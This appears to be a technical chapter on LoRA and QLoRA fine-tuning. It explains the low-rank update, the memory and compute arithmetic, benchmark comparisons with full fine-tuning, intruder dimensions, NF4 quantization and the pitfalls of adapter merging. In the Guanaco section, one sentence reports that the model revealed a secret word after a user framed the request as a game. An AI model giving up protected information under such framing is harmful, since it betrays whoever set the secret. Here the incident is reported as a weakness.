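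The largest open models have grown so much that they need many GPUs even when their weights are stored in about 4 bits. The 4.55-bit file of Kimi K2 Thinking would take up about 584 GB of the 640 GB of memory on eight 80 GB A100s. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone would need eighteen of these GPUs at 4 bits per parameter.

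## Fine-tuning a small added part of the model: LoRA

Storing weights in 4 bits makes a large model small enough to run, but full fine-tuning would still need memory for a gradient and an optimizer state for every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids most of that memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. LoRA has since become the standard method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The paper reported that LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning or better, but later experiments show that this depends on the amount of training data, the settings and what is measured.

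### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where the change ΔW contains as many numbers as W₀ itself. LoRA writes the change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r) × BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is typically between 8 and 64. Multiplying by A condenses the k input numbers into r numbers, and multiplying by B expands these into a correction for each of the d outputs. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

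Suppose W₀ is a 3 by 3 matrix and the rank is 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), the rows of BA are (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of A. A rank-1 correction can therefore respond to only one pattern in the input and move the output along only one direction. A rank-16 correction can combine 16 rank-1 corrections.

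Hu and colleagues expected so few directions to be enough because earlier research had found that fine-tuning could still succeed when confined to a small random subspace of the parameters. They guessed that the change to each weight matrix would also have a low rank.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. A and B can't both start at zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so neither would ever change. Dividing BA by r keeps the first training steps about the same size at any rank, so researchers don't have to search for a new learning rate whenever they change r.

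After training, the software can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W₀. The merged model runs at the same speed as the original. Researchers can also keep the adapter (the trained A and B matrices) in a separate file and load different adapters onto one copy of the model.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million parameters. At rank 16, B and A have 8,192 × 16 parameters each, for a total of 262,144, or 0.39% of the original number, and this total doubles if the rank doubles.

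### Where LoRA saves memory

Fully fine-tuning that one matrix takes 1.07 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes 134 MB at 16 bits per parameter, and the adapter takes about 4 MB including its gradients and optimizer state. The frozen matrix must still be stored, but it needs no gradients, master copy or optimizer state.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, did the same calculation for whole models, with adapters equal to 1% of the parameters. A 7B model needs 112 GB for full fine-tuning and about 15 GB with LoRA, of which 14 GB is frozen weights. By the same arithmetic, a 33B model needs about 71 GB with LoRA. Four 24 GB cards can hold that, but at 16 bytes per parameter they could fully fine-tune a model of only about 6 billion parameters. A 65B model still needs about 140 GB with LoRA, so QLoRA also stores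 the frozen weights in 4 bits.

These figures leave out activations. LoRA does not reduce activation memory, because the error signal must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. When Biderman and colleagues trained a 7B model on eight 80 GB H100s, LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% with small batches (few texts per training step) but only about 15% with larger ones. The savings per GPU were also smaller than on a single GPU, because the eight GPUs already split the optimizer states between them.

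LoRA needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back, and one to compute the gradient of the weights. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller ones. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA raised GPT-3's training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU. But Biderman and colleagues, using a standard open-source library, found that LoRA was about 15% slower than full fine-tuning, because the small extra multiplications add overhead.

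### Earlier adapters and prompt tuning

Methods for training a small part of a model existed before LoRA. In 2019, Houlsby and colleagues introduced adapters, small trainable layers placed between the existing ones. The GPU has to compute adapters in sequence with the other layers, and when Hu and colleagues ran GPT-2 on one short text at a time, adapters increased the processing time by 21% to 30%. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning, both from 2021, leave the existing layers unchanged and train artificial tokens, which are vectors that correspond to no real word. The software places these tokens before the user's text, so they take up some of the text length that the model can process. On GPT-3, performance dropped sharply with more than 256 of them. A fourth method, BitFit, trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. LoRA avoids both the delay of adapters and the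 loss of text length.

### The GPT-3 results

Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, a factor of about 3. The frozen weights, stored at 16 bits each, take up the remaining 350 GB. The original 1.2 TB is less than 7 bytes per parameter. Compared with the usual 12 or 16 bytes, the reduction would be six- to eightfold.

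Using rank 4 and adapting only two of the four matrices in each attention layer reduced the number of trained parameters much further, by a factor of about 10,000. Each adapter took up 35 MB, so 100 customised versions of GPT-3 needed about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

The team compared methods on three tasks: turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), and summarising conversations (SAMSum). The first two scores in the table are percentages of correct answers, and the third measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

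| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MultiNLI | SAMSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| BitFit | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Artificial tokens at the input | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| Artificial tokens at every layer | 20.2 million | 70.1 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Adapter layers | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
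| LoRA, rank 8 | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Scores typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore tied on WikiSQL, and LoRA did better on the other two. Full fine-tuning also scored lower than BitFit on MultiNLI, which suggests that the settings for the full fine-tuning run were poorly chosen. Training GPT-3 was expensive, which limited how many settings the team could try.

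Raising the rank from 1 to 64 made almost no difference on the first two tasks, which supports the guess that the change needed in fine-tuning has a low rank. But all three tasks rely on skills that GPT-3 largely had already. Hu and colleagues did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and gave a task in a different language from the one the model was trained on as a possible exception.

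### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harder tasks, code and mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used questions with answers, 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and went through them up to 16 times. For each setting, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They applied LoRA to all the attention and feedforward matrices.

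They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three tests of common sense and science unrelated to the training data. The table shows the best learning score and the forgetting score at the end of training, both in percent. A lower forgetting score means the model forgot more.

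| Training | Learning, LoRA rank 256 | Learning, full | Unrelated tests, LoRA rank 256 | Unrelated tests, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 29.3 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 41.4 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

In continued pretraining, LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning even at rank 256, and the gap grew with the amount of data. On code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to slightly exceed the score full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. In instruction fine-tuning, rank 256 closed the gap, but the lower ranks that most researchers use did not always. After four passes through the code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%, compared with 47.0% for full fine-tuning. A lower rank was enough for mathematics,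 where rank 64 came within two points of the best full fine-tuning score.

LoRA led to much less forgetting than full fine-tuning on code, but on mathematics there was hardly any difference at rank 256. LoRA also kept the model's answers to programming problems more varied than full fine-tuning did. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of chat and instruction data, the two methods performed about equally, even at low ranks.

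Biderman and colleagues then looked at how full fine-tuning had changed the weights in the code pretraining runs. In one typical 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, capturing 90% of the variation in the change required a rank above 1,500. Across the model, the required ranks were 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, even after only 250 million tokens. These high ranks cast doubt on the original reason for expecting LoRA to work, although the team points out that a good low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

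### Intruder dimensions

Two models can score the same on the task they were trained for and still differ in other ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a strength, called the singular value. The strongest pieces have the most influence on what the matrix does.

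Full fine-tuning mostly made slight adjustments to the strongest directions in the original matrix. LoRA added new ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. An intruder dimension is thus a mixture of many original directions that closely resembles none of them. An equal mixture of 4,096 directions, for example, has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

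They examined RoBERTa, a small model they had trained on six classification tasks, and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. Looking at the ten strongest directions in each matrix, they found intruder dimensions in the LoRA models, including the Llama models at ranks up to at least 256, but almost never in the fully fine-tuned models. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none.

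Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more. In a set of RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and forgetting was 0.97, and in the Llama models it was 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the task itself. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing its strength to 30% reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause part of the forgetting.

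LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning after ordinary training on a single task, even when both reached the same accuracy. But at high learning rates, it forgot more than full fine-tuning. When the team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each one, every task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

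*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning and left the model's input and output layers unchanged because they had no adapters. But even a small low-rank change can produce a direction strong enough to rank among the top ten, because it puts all its strength into a few directions.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

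*LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, examined when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning, at ranks from 1 to 512, and tried a range of learning rates for every combination. They compared loss instead of test scores because loss varies less from run to run.

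High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at the same rate. Lower ranks followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened. Parity depended on two choices that many earlier experiments had made differently:

- **Adapters on all layers.** Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers. Thinking Machines Lab found that this did worse than adapting only the feedforward layers, which hold most of the parameters, even when both versions trained about 250 million parameters.
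- **A higher learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and very short runs seemed to need about 15.

Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this difference matters little to a group with few GPUs. Hugging Face has a guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, to reproducing the results with its open-source training library.

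Thinking Machines Lab explains the results by how much information an adapter can store. Earlier experiments had found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so it could store roughly 1.3 billion bits. That is far less than the 20 billion bits in the continued pretraining data of Biderman and colleagues, but far more than the 73 to 103 million bits in their instruction data. Consistent with this estimate, LoRA fell behind on the pretraining data and kept up on the instruction data.

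Limited capacity does not explain every gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter scored 11 points below full fine-tuning after four passes over the code instructions, even though its roughly 40 million parameters could hold about 80 million bits, which should be enough for that data. The two studies may differ here because they measured different things. A program either passes its tests or fails, so a small difference in loss can become a large difference on HumanEval.

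Larger comparisons suggest that LoRA nearly matches full fine-tuning on ordinary fine-tuning data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning reached a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, although nearby rates performed almost as well. The factor of ten is therefore only a sensible place to start a search. Earlier research reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples when both methods used the same training procedure and 10 to 20 runs each. Some older reports of parity had used the same data to pick the best checkpoint and to report its score.

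This is consistent with the findings of Shuttleworth and colleagues, who compared the weights and forgetting of models that performed equally well on the tasks they were fine-tuned on. Equal scores may be enough for someone who wants a model that solves mathematics problems. They are weaker evidence for someone studying the side effects of training, and LoRA and full fine-tuning can give different results in safety experiments.

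### Reinforcement learning needs very few parameters

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this kind of training on three sets of mathematics problems, even at rank 1.

The capacity argument fits this result well. A model learning from a written solution gets information from every token, but in this kind of reinforcement learning it gets only one score per answer, or about 1 bit if answers are scored only as right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so training could provide at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

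*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trained parameters much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, combines fixed random matrices with the strongest directions of each weight matrix and trains only the mixing proportions, which all layers can share. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions reached only 83%.

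Such a small change can't contain much new mathematics, so it probably helps the model make better use of what it had already learned. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems, and Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for some of its tests for that reason. The result also depends on the model. On a set of six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but gave the related Qwen2.5-7B-Math only about 30%.

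Full fine-tuning shows a similar pattern. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the rank-1 part of the change made by full reinforcement learning is enough to recover most of the gain in reasoning. LoRA still sometimes performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition. But LoRA can cost very little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5B model for about $9.

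### Variants that try to close the gap

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. PiSSA sets the starting values of A and B from the strongest directions of the original matrix instead of using random numbers and zeros, while MiLoRA uses the weakest directions. DoRA trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately, and LoRA+ gives A and B different learning rates.

Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025), in *LoFT*, tried to make each LoRA step resemble a step of full fine-tuning. If G is the gradient for the whole matrix and η the learning rate, one plain LoRA step (leaving out the scaling factor) changes the matrix by

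−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

whereas full fine-tuning changes it by −ηG. The last term appears because both matrices change at once, so LoFT updates them in turn. It also rescales the gradients, so that the step no longer depends on how the strength of the correction is divided between A and B. A further problem comes from Adam's running averages, which describe past gradients in terms of old versions of A and B. LoFT converts the averages whenever the matrices change. At full rank, the method becomes identical to ordinary fine-tuning with Adam.

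At rank 16, LoFT beat plain LoRA on eight common-sense tests by an average of 2.5 points with LLaMA-7B, 11.8 with LLaMA2-7B and 0.7 with LLaMA3-8B. In an image classification comparison, LoFT averaged 76.1%, against 75.9% for full fine-tuning and 75.5% for LoRA. It uses up to 26% more memory than LoRA, but a simpler version uses less than 6% more and performs almost as well.

The 11.8-point gain probably comes more from a weak baseline than from LoFT. Plain LoRA scored lower on LLaMA2-7B than on the older LLaMA-7B, and got only 50% on a test of yes-or-no questions, which suggests that its training had gone wrong. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that such comparisons are common, with 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants giving results at a fixed learning rate.

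Lee and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for plain LoRA and nine variants, including LoFT, and found little difference between the methods at their best rates. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten were within 0.84 points of each other. Four of the variants, not including LoFT, also stayed within 2 points of plain LoRA on models of up to 13B. Comparing methods at a single fixed rate can be misleading. On mathematics with a 1B model, PiSSA beat LoRA by 4.6 points at a low rate but lost by 1.4 at a rate 32 times higher. With the best rate for each, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and explains that plain LoRA starts with small gradients, so it learns too slowly at the low rates that suit some variants.

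If the low rank itself limits LoRA, a better update rule can't remove that limit. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) therefore fully trains the parts of the model least suited to a low-rank change and uses LoRA for the rest. This loses some of LoRA's memory savings.

Reducing forgetting may be a better goal for new variants, because Lee and colleagues compared only accuracy on the trained tasks. The method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's earlier skills, and kept performance on those skills about 4 points higher than plain LoRA did. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update can get before an intruder dimension appears, and its predictions were accurate to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using these predictions to limit each layer's update cut forgetting by 62% in the model most prone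 to it, with no loss on the new task.

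## Fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU: QLoRA

Training a 65B model with LoRA takes roughly 140 GB of memory, of which the frozen 16-bit weights take up 130 GB. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington released in 2023, stores those weights in 4 bits and trains 16-bit LoRA adapters on top of them. Methods such as GPTQ round a model's weights so that it can run on less memory, whereas QLoRA trains the adapters after rounding, so they can also learn to correct some of the rounding error.

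### One training step

A training step in QLoRA goes as follows:

1. The text reaches a layer as 16-bit activations. The software converts the layer's 4-bit weights to 16 bits, multiplies the activations by them, adds the adapter's output and discards the 16-bit copy.
2. The software measures the error in the model's prediction and passes it back from the last layer to the first. The error signal has to go through the frozen weights, so the software converts each layer to 16 bits again.
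3. The software computes gradients only for the two adapter matrices, and Adam updates them. The 4-bit weights never change.

In the notation of the LoRA formula, each layer computes

h = D(W₄)x + (α/r) × BAx

where W₄ holds the 4-bit weights and D is the conversion to 16 bits.

Training the 4-bit weights directly would fail because a typical update is much smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would erase it. QLoRA avoids this by putting every update in the 16-bit adapter. The temporary 16-bit copies need little memory. The largest matrix that QLoRA stores in 4 bits in the 65B LLaMA model has about 180 million weights and takes 0.36 GB at 16 bits.

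The repeated conversions take time. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which QLoRA trains at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of ordinary LoRA.

### NF4

The weights of a trained model cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so a format with evenly spaced values has too few values near zero, where most weights are. Dettmers and colleagues designed a 4-bit format for this shape, 4-bit NormalFloat or NF4. It divides a normal distribution into slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice, and scales the results to run from −1 to 1. The designers also fixed one value at exactly zero. The 16 values, rounded to two decimals, are:

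−1, −0.70, −0.53, −0.39, −0.28, −0.18, −0.09, 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.56, 0.72, 1

Neighbouring values are less than 0.1 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. Even spacing would put them 0.13 apart everywhere.

To store a weight, the software divides it by the largest absolute value in its block of 64, as in absmax quantization, and keeps the 4-bit code of the nearest NF4 value. If the largest absolute value in the block is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.375. The nearest NF4 value is 0.338, so the software later recovers the weight as 0.027.

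The team tested the assumption of normality on the 7B LLaMA model. The statistical test rejected 7.5% of units, compared with the roughly 5% it should reject by chance if all were normal. NF4 also did better than other formats, with a mean perplexity of 27.41 across models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, compared with 31.07 for the 4-bit floating-point values that MXFP4 uses and 34.34 for 4-bit integers.

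NF4 is not quite information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights, although the QLoRA paper says it is. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, pointed out that the software divides each weight by its block's largest value before rounding it. A larger block usually has a larger maximum, which pushes the other weights closer to zero, so the best 16 values depend on the block size. NF4 therefore doesn't use its values equally often, but Yoshida also found that formats that do use them equally often work less well for language models. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) explains that the goal should be small rounding error rather than equal use. In Yoshida's preliminary tests, a format corrected for block size consistently beat NF4 only with large blocks, so the mistake matters little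 at QLoRA's block size of 64.

### Double quantization and paged optimizers

With a 32-bit scale for every block of 64 weights, the scales add 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight, or about 4 GB for a 65B model. Double quantization rounds the scales too. It groups them in blocks of 256, subtracts their mean (all scales are positive, so this centres them on zero), and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit scale per group. The overhead becomes

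8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

which saves about 3 GB at 65B. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from this step.

Paged optimizers handle short peaks in memory use. A batch with an unusually long text can need more memory than the GPU has left, which crashes ordinary training software. QLoRA lets NVIDIA's software move the optimizer state automatically between the GPU and the computer's main memory. The state moves to main memory when the GPU runs out of space and returns when Adam needs it for the next update. The team reported no detailed measurements of how much paging slows training, because long texts were rare in its data, but with a batch size of 16, the 65B model trained as fast with paging as without it.

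### The memory budget on a 48 GB card

The table shows the estimated memory needed to train the 65B LLaMA model with the settings that Dettmers and colleagues used for their chatbots. They put rank-64 adapters on all the linear layers, which gives about 800 million trained parameters, or 1.2% of the model. That is six times the 0.2% common for LoRA.

| Part | Memory |
| --- | --- |
| 65 billion weights at 4 bits | 32.5 GB |
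| Scales, after double quantization | 1.0 GB |
| Extra memory for keeping the input and output layers at 16 bits | 0.8 GB |
| Adapters at 16 bits | 1.6 GB |
| Gradients of the adapters at 16 bits | 1.6 GB |
| Adam's two running averages at 32 bits | 6.4 GB |
| Checkpointed activations for one text of 512 tokens | 0.7 GB |
| Total | 44.6 GB |

The 4-bit weights and their scales take 33.5 GB. The total leaves about 3 GB of GPU memory for temporary copies and for recomputing activations, so a longer text can easily exceed the limit. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits would cut them from 6.4 GB to about 1.6 GB.

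Gradient checkpointing saves more memory than shrinking the adapters. In a 7B model with small adapters, the team found that the adapters took up 26 MB and the gradients of the layer inputs took up 567 MB. Checkpointing reduced the gradients to 18 MB per sequence, which left enough memory for large adapters.

The paper lists 41 GB for the 65B model in a table that compares finished chatbots. This can't be the peak memory use during training, because the same table lists 21 GB for the 33B model, and Dettmers and colleagues found that training a 33B model didn't quite fit on a 24 GB card without paging. More likely, 41 GB is the size of the loaded model with its adapter. By the estimates above, that should take about 36 GB, or 37.5 GB if the software holds the adapter in 32 bits. Software overhead or less compact storage probably accounts for the remaining 4 or 5 GB. The gap is similar at 7B,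 where the team measured 5,048 MB for the 4-bit base model and the same arithmetic gives about 3.9 GB.

### Does it match 16-bit fine-tuning?

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train more than 1,000 models with 80 million to 65 billion parameters. To compare QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA, they trained LLaMA models on two sets of instructions, Alpaca and FLAN v2, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

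| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, 16-bit LoRA | Alpaca, QLoRA | FLAN v2, 16-bit LoRA | FLAN v2, QLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 35.1 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 44.5 |
| 13B | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| 65B | 63.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 63.9 |

The paper gives the mean as 53.1 for QLoRA and 53.0 for 16-bit LoRA, although the eight QLoRA scores it prints also average 53.0. Individual scores for the two methods differ by up to 1.4 points in either direction. With ordinary 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of NF4, the mean was 52.2.

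The 65B comparison is a weak test of whether QLoRA learns as well as 16-bit LoRA. Fine-tuning hardly changed the score, so a run that had learned almost nothing would also have tied. The 7B model trained on FLAN v2 is more informative, since 16-bit LoRA raised its score by 10.5 points and QLoRA by 9.4.

The evidence comparing QLoRA with full fine-tuning comes from smaller models. The team's systematic comparison went up to T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 54.9 after full fine-tuning, 55.4 with LoRA and 55.3 with QLoRA on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. For the 11B version, which the team did not fully fine-tune itself, the paper lists 62.0 for full fine-tuning and 60.9 for QLoRA. The paper states that it did not establish a match at 33B and 65B because the comparison would have cost too much. The claim of equal quality is therefore an extrapolation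 for the largest models, where researchers most need QLoRA.

In a smaller experiment with the 7B LLaMA model, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Alpaca only when every linear layer had an adapter. The rank then made no difference. LoRA did worse with adapters on just the query and value matrices in the attention layers, which was the usual practice at the time. Thinking Machines Lab reached the same conclusion about adapter placement two years later.

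### Guanaco

The best-known models trained with QLoRA were the Guanaco chatbots, in sizes from 7B to 65B. Dettmers and colleagues trained them on 9,209 examples from OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training the 65B version took 24 hours on one professional GPU, and training the 33B version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card.

The paper's most quoted result is that Guanaco 65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on a set of 80 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 compared an answer from Guanaco with one from the ChatGPT of early 2023 and gave each a mark out of ten. The 95% confidence interval is ±4.4 points, so it overlaps with those of Guanaco 33B (97.8%) and of Vicuna 13B (94.9%), a chatbot that other researchers had made by full fine-tuning. GPT-4 also tended to give higher marks to the answer that came first. Guanaco 65B scored 101.9% in one order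 and 96.7% in the other, which average to 99.3%.

The team considered the percentages unreliable and preferred tournaments, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Results are in Elo points, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Human judges put Guanaco 65B well ahead of ChatGPT on the 80 prompts, 1,023 to 916. On a larger set of 953 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT was slightly ahead, 1,015 to 1,008. GPT-4 rated its own answers at 1,348 on the 80 prompts, while humans rated them at 1,176. The two kinds of judge disagreed most about Guanaco 7B, which humans ranked third of eight systems and GPT-4 ranked last.

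Good answers to 80 general questions are also weak evidence of other abilities. In the team's own examples, Guanaco 65B confidently gave a wrong birth year, called 1,833 a prime number, and revealed a secret word after the user described the request as a game.

Guanaco is better evidence about the choice of data. A 65B model trained on a large sample of FLAN v2 reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's performance, about half of Guanaco's score, despite scoring higher on MMLU (63.9% against 62.2%). The gap is far wider than the confidence intervals. Because each training run needed only one GPU, the team could compare eight datasets at four model sizes.

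### Later tests

Later experiments mostly confirm that QLoRA performs about as well as 16-bit LoRA on models with billions of parameters. Islam trained six models of up to 14B parameters on common-sense questions. On phi-1.5, which has 1.4 billion parameters, QLoRA averaged 74.7% over eight tests, compared with 74.8% for 16-bit LoRA, and reduced peak memory from 5.18 to 3.83 GiB. *QuAILoRA* (2024) found that quantization error appeared to do less harm as models got larger, up to 13B, the largest size in its downstream tests.

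QLoRA falls further behind LoRA on small models. Nina, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering*, trained two language models on a 20 GB GPU. After two passes through the data, QLoRA was 4.8 points behind LoRA on the model with 110 million parameters, but only 1.3 points behind on the one with 335 million. Both methods were further behind full fine-tuning, perhaps partly because the adapters covered only the attention layers. QLoRA's score on the smaller model rose from 53.5 at the learning rate normally used for full fine-tuning to 73.2 at a rate about five times higher. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that QLoRA needed a higher learning rate to learn despite the rounding noise.

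Another result conflicts with the original paper's suggestion that training can fully recover what rounding loses. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) found that a 4-bit LLaMA3-8B scored lower on MMLU after QLoRA training on Alpaca than before it. Heavily trained models such as LLaMA3-8B may be harder to compress. However, training on Alpaca also lowered the score of the original 65B LLaMA, even with 16-bit LoRA, so the data may be part of the cause. In either case, the adapter is trained only to fit the examples, so a small set of instructions is unlikely to restore knowledge that those examples don't cover.

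### Merging the adapter

With ordinary LoRA, researchers can add the finished adapter to the original weights without any downside. With QLoRA, adding the 16-bit adapter to the 4-bit weights produces a 16-bit model. Getting back to 4 bits requires rounding, which can undo the training, because most of the adapter's changes are smaller than half the gap between neighboring 4-bit values and those weights round back to their previous values.

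*Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) shows that merging the adapter into the model and rounding to 4 bits can erase the entire gain from fine-tuning. With the adapter kept separate, QLoRA came within 1.5 points of 16-bit fine-tuning on all nine of the paper's measures. On one of them, it scored 57.2%, against 57.9% for 16-bit fine-tuning, but after merging and rounding it scored 0%, the same as the model before fine-tuning.

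Models released in 4-bit formats, such as gpt-oss, have the same problem. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 39 percentage points from merging adapters into such models and rounding again. A rounding method that picks the closest 4-bit match tends to return the original model, since its weights are already exact 4-bit values. The paper's method therefore trains only the scales that blocks of weights share and leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged. It rounds the scales to the format's permitted values throughout training, so merging doesn't change the trained model. The method worked on models with more than 100 billion parameters.

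The simplest solution for a research group is to keep the adapter in a separate file and load it onto the same 4-bit model it was trained on. In one test, Li and colleagues found that text generation was 24% slower this way than with a merged model, but the slowdown rarely matters in an experiment.

### Successors

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes several methods that build on QLoRA. LoftQ chooses the quantized weights so that a low-rank adapter can correct as much of the rounding error as possible from the start. IR-QLoRA is designed to keep training stable below 4 bits, and QA-LoRA to keep the merged model in low precision. *LowRA* (2025) goes below 2 bits per weight by varying the precision within each matrix, whereas QLoRA uses 4 bits everywhere.

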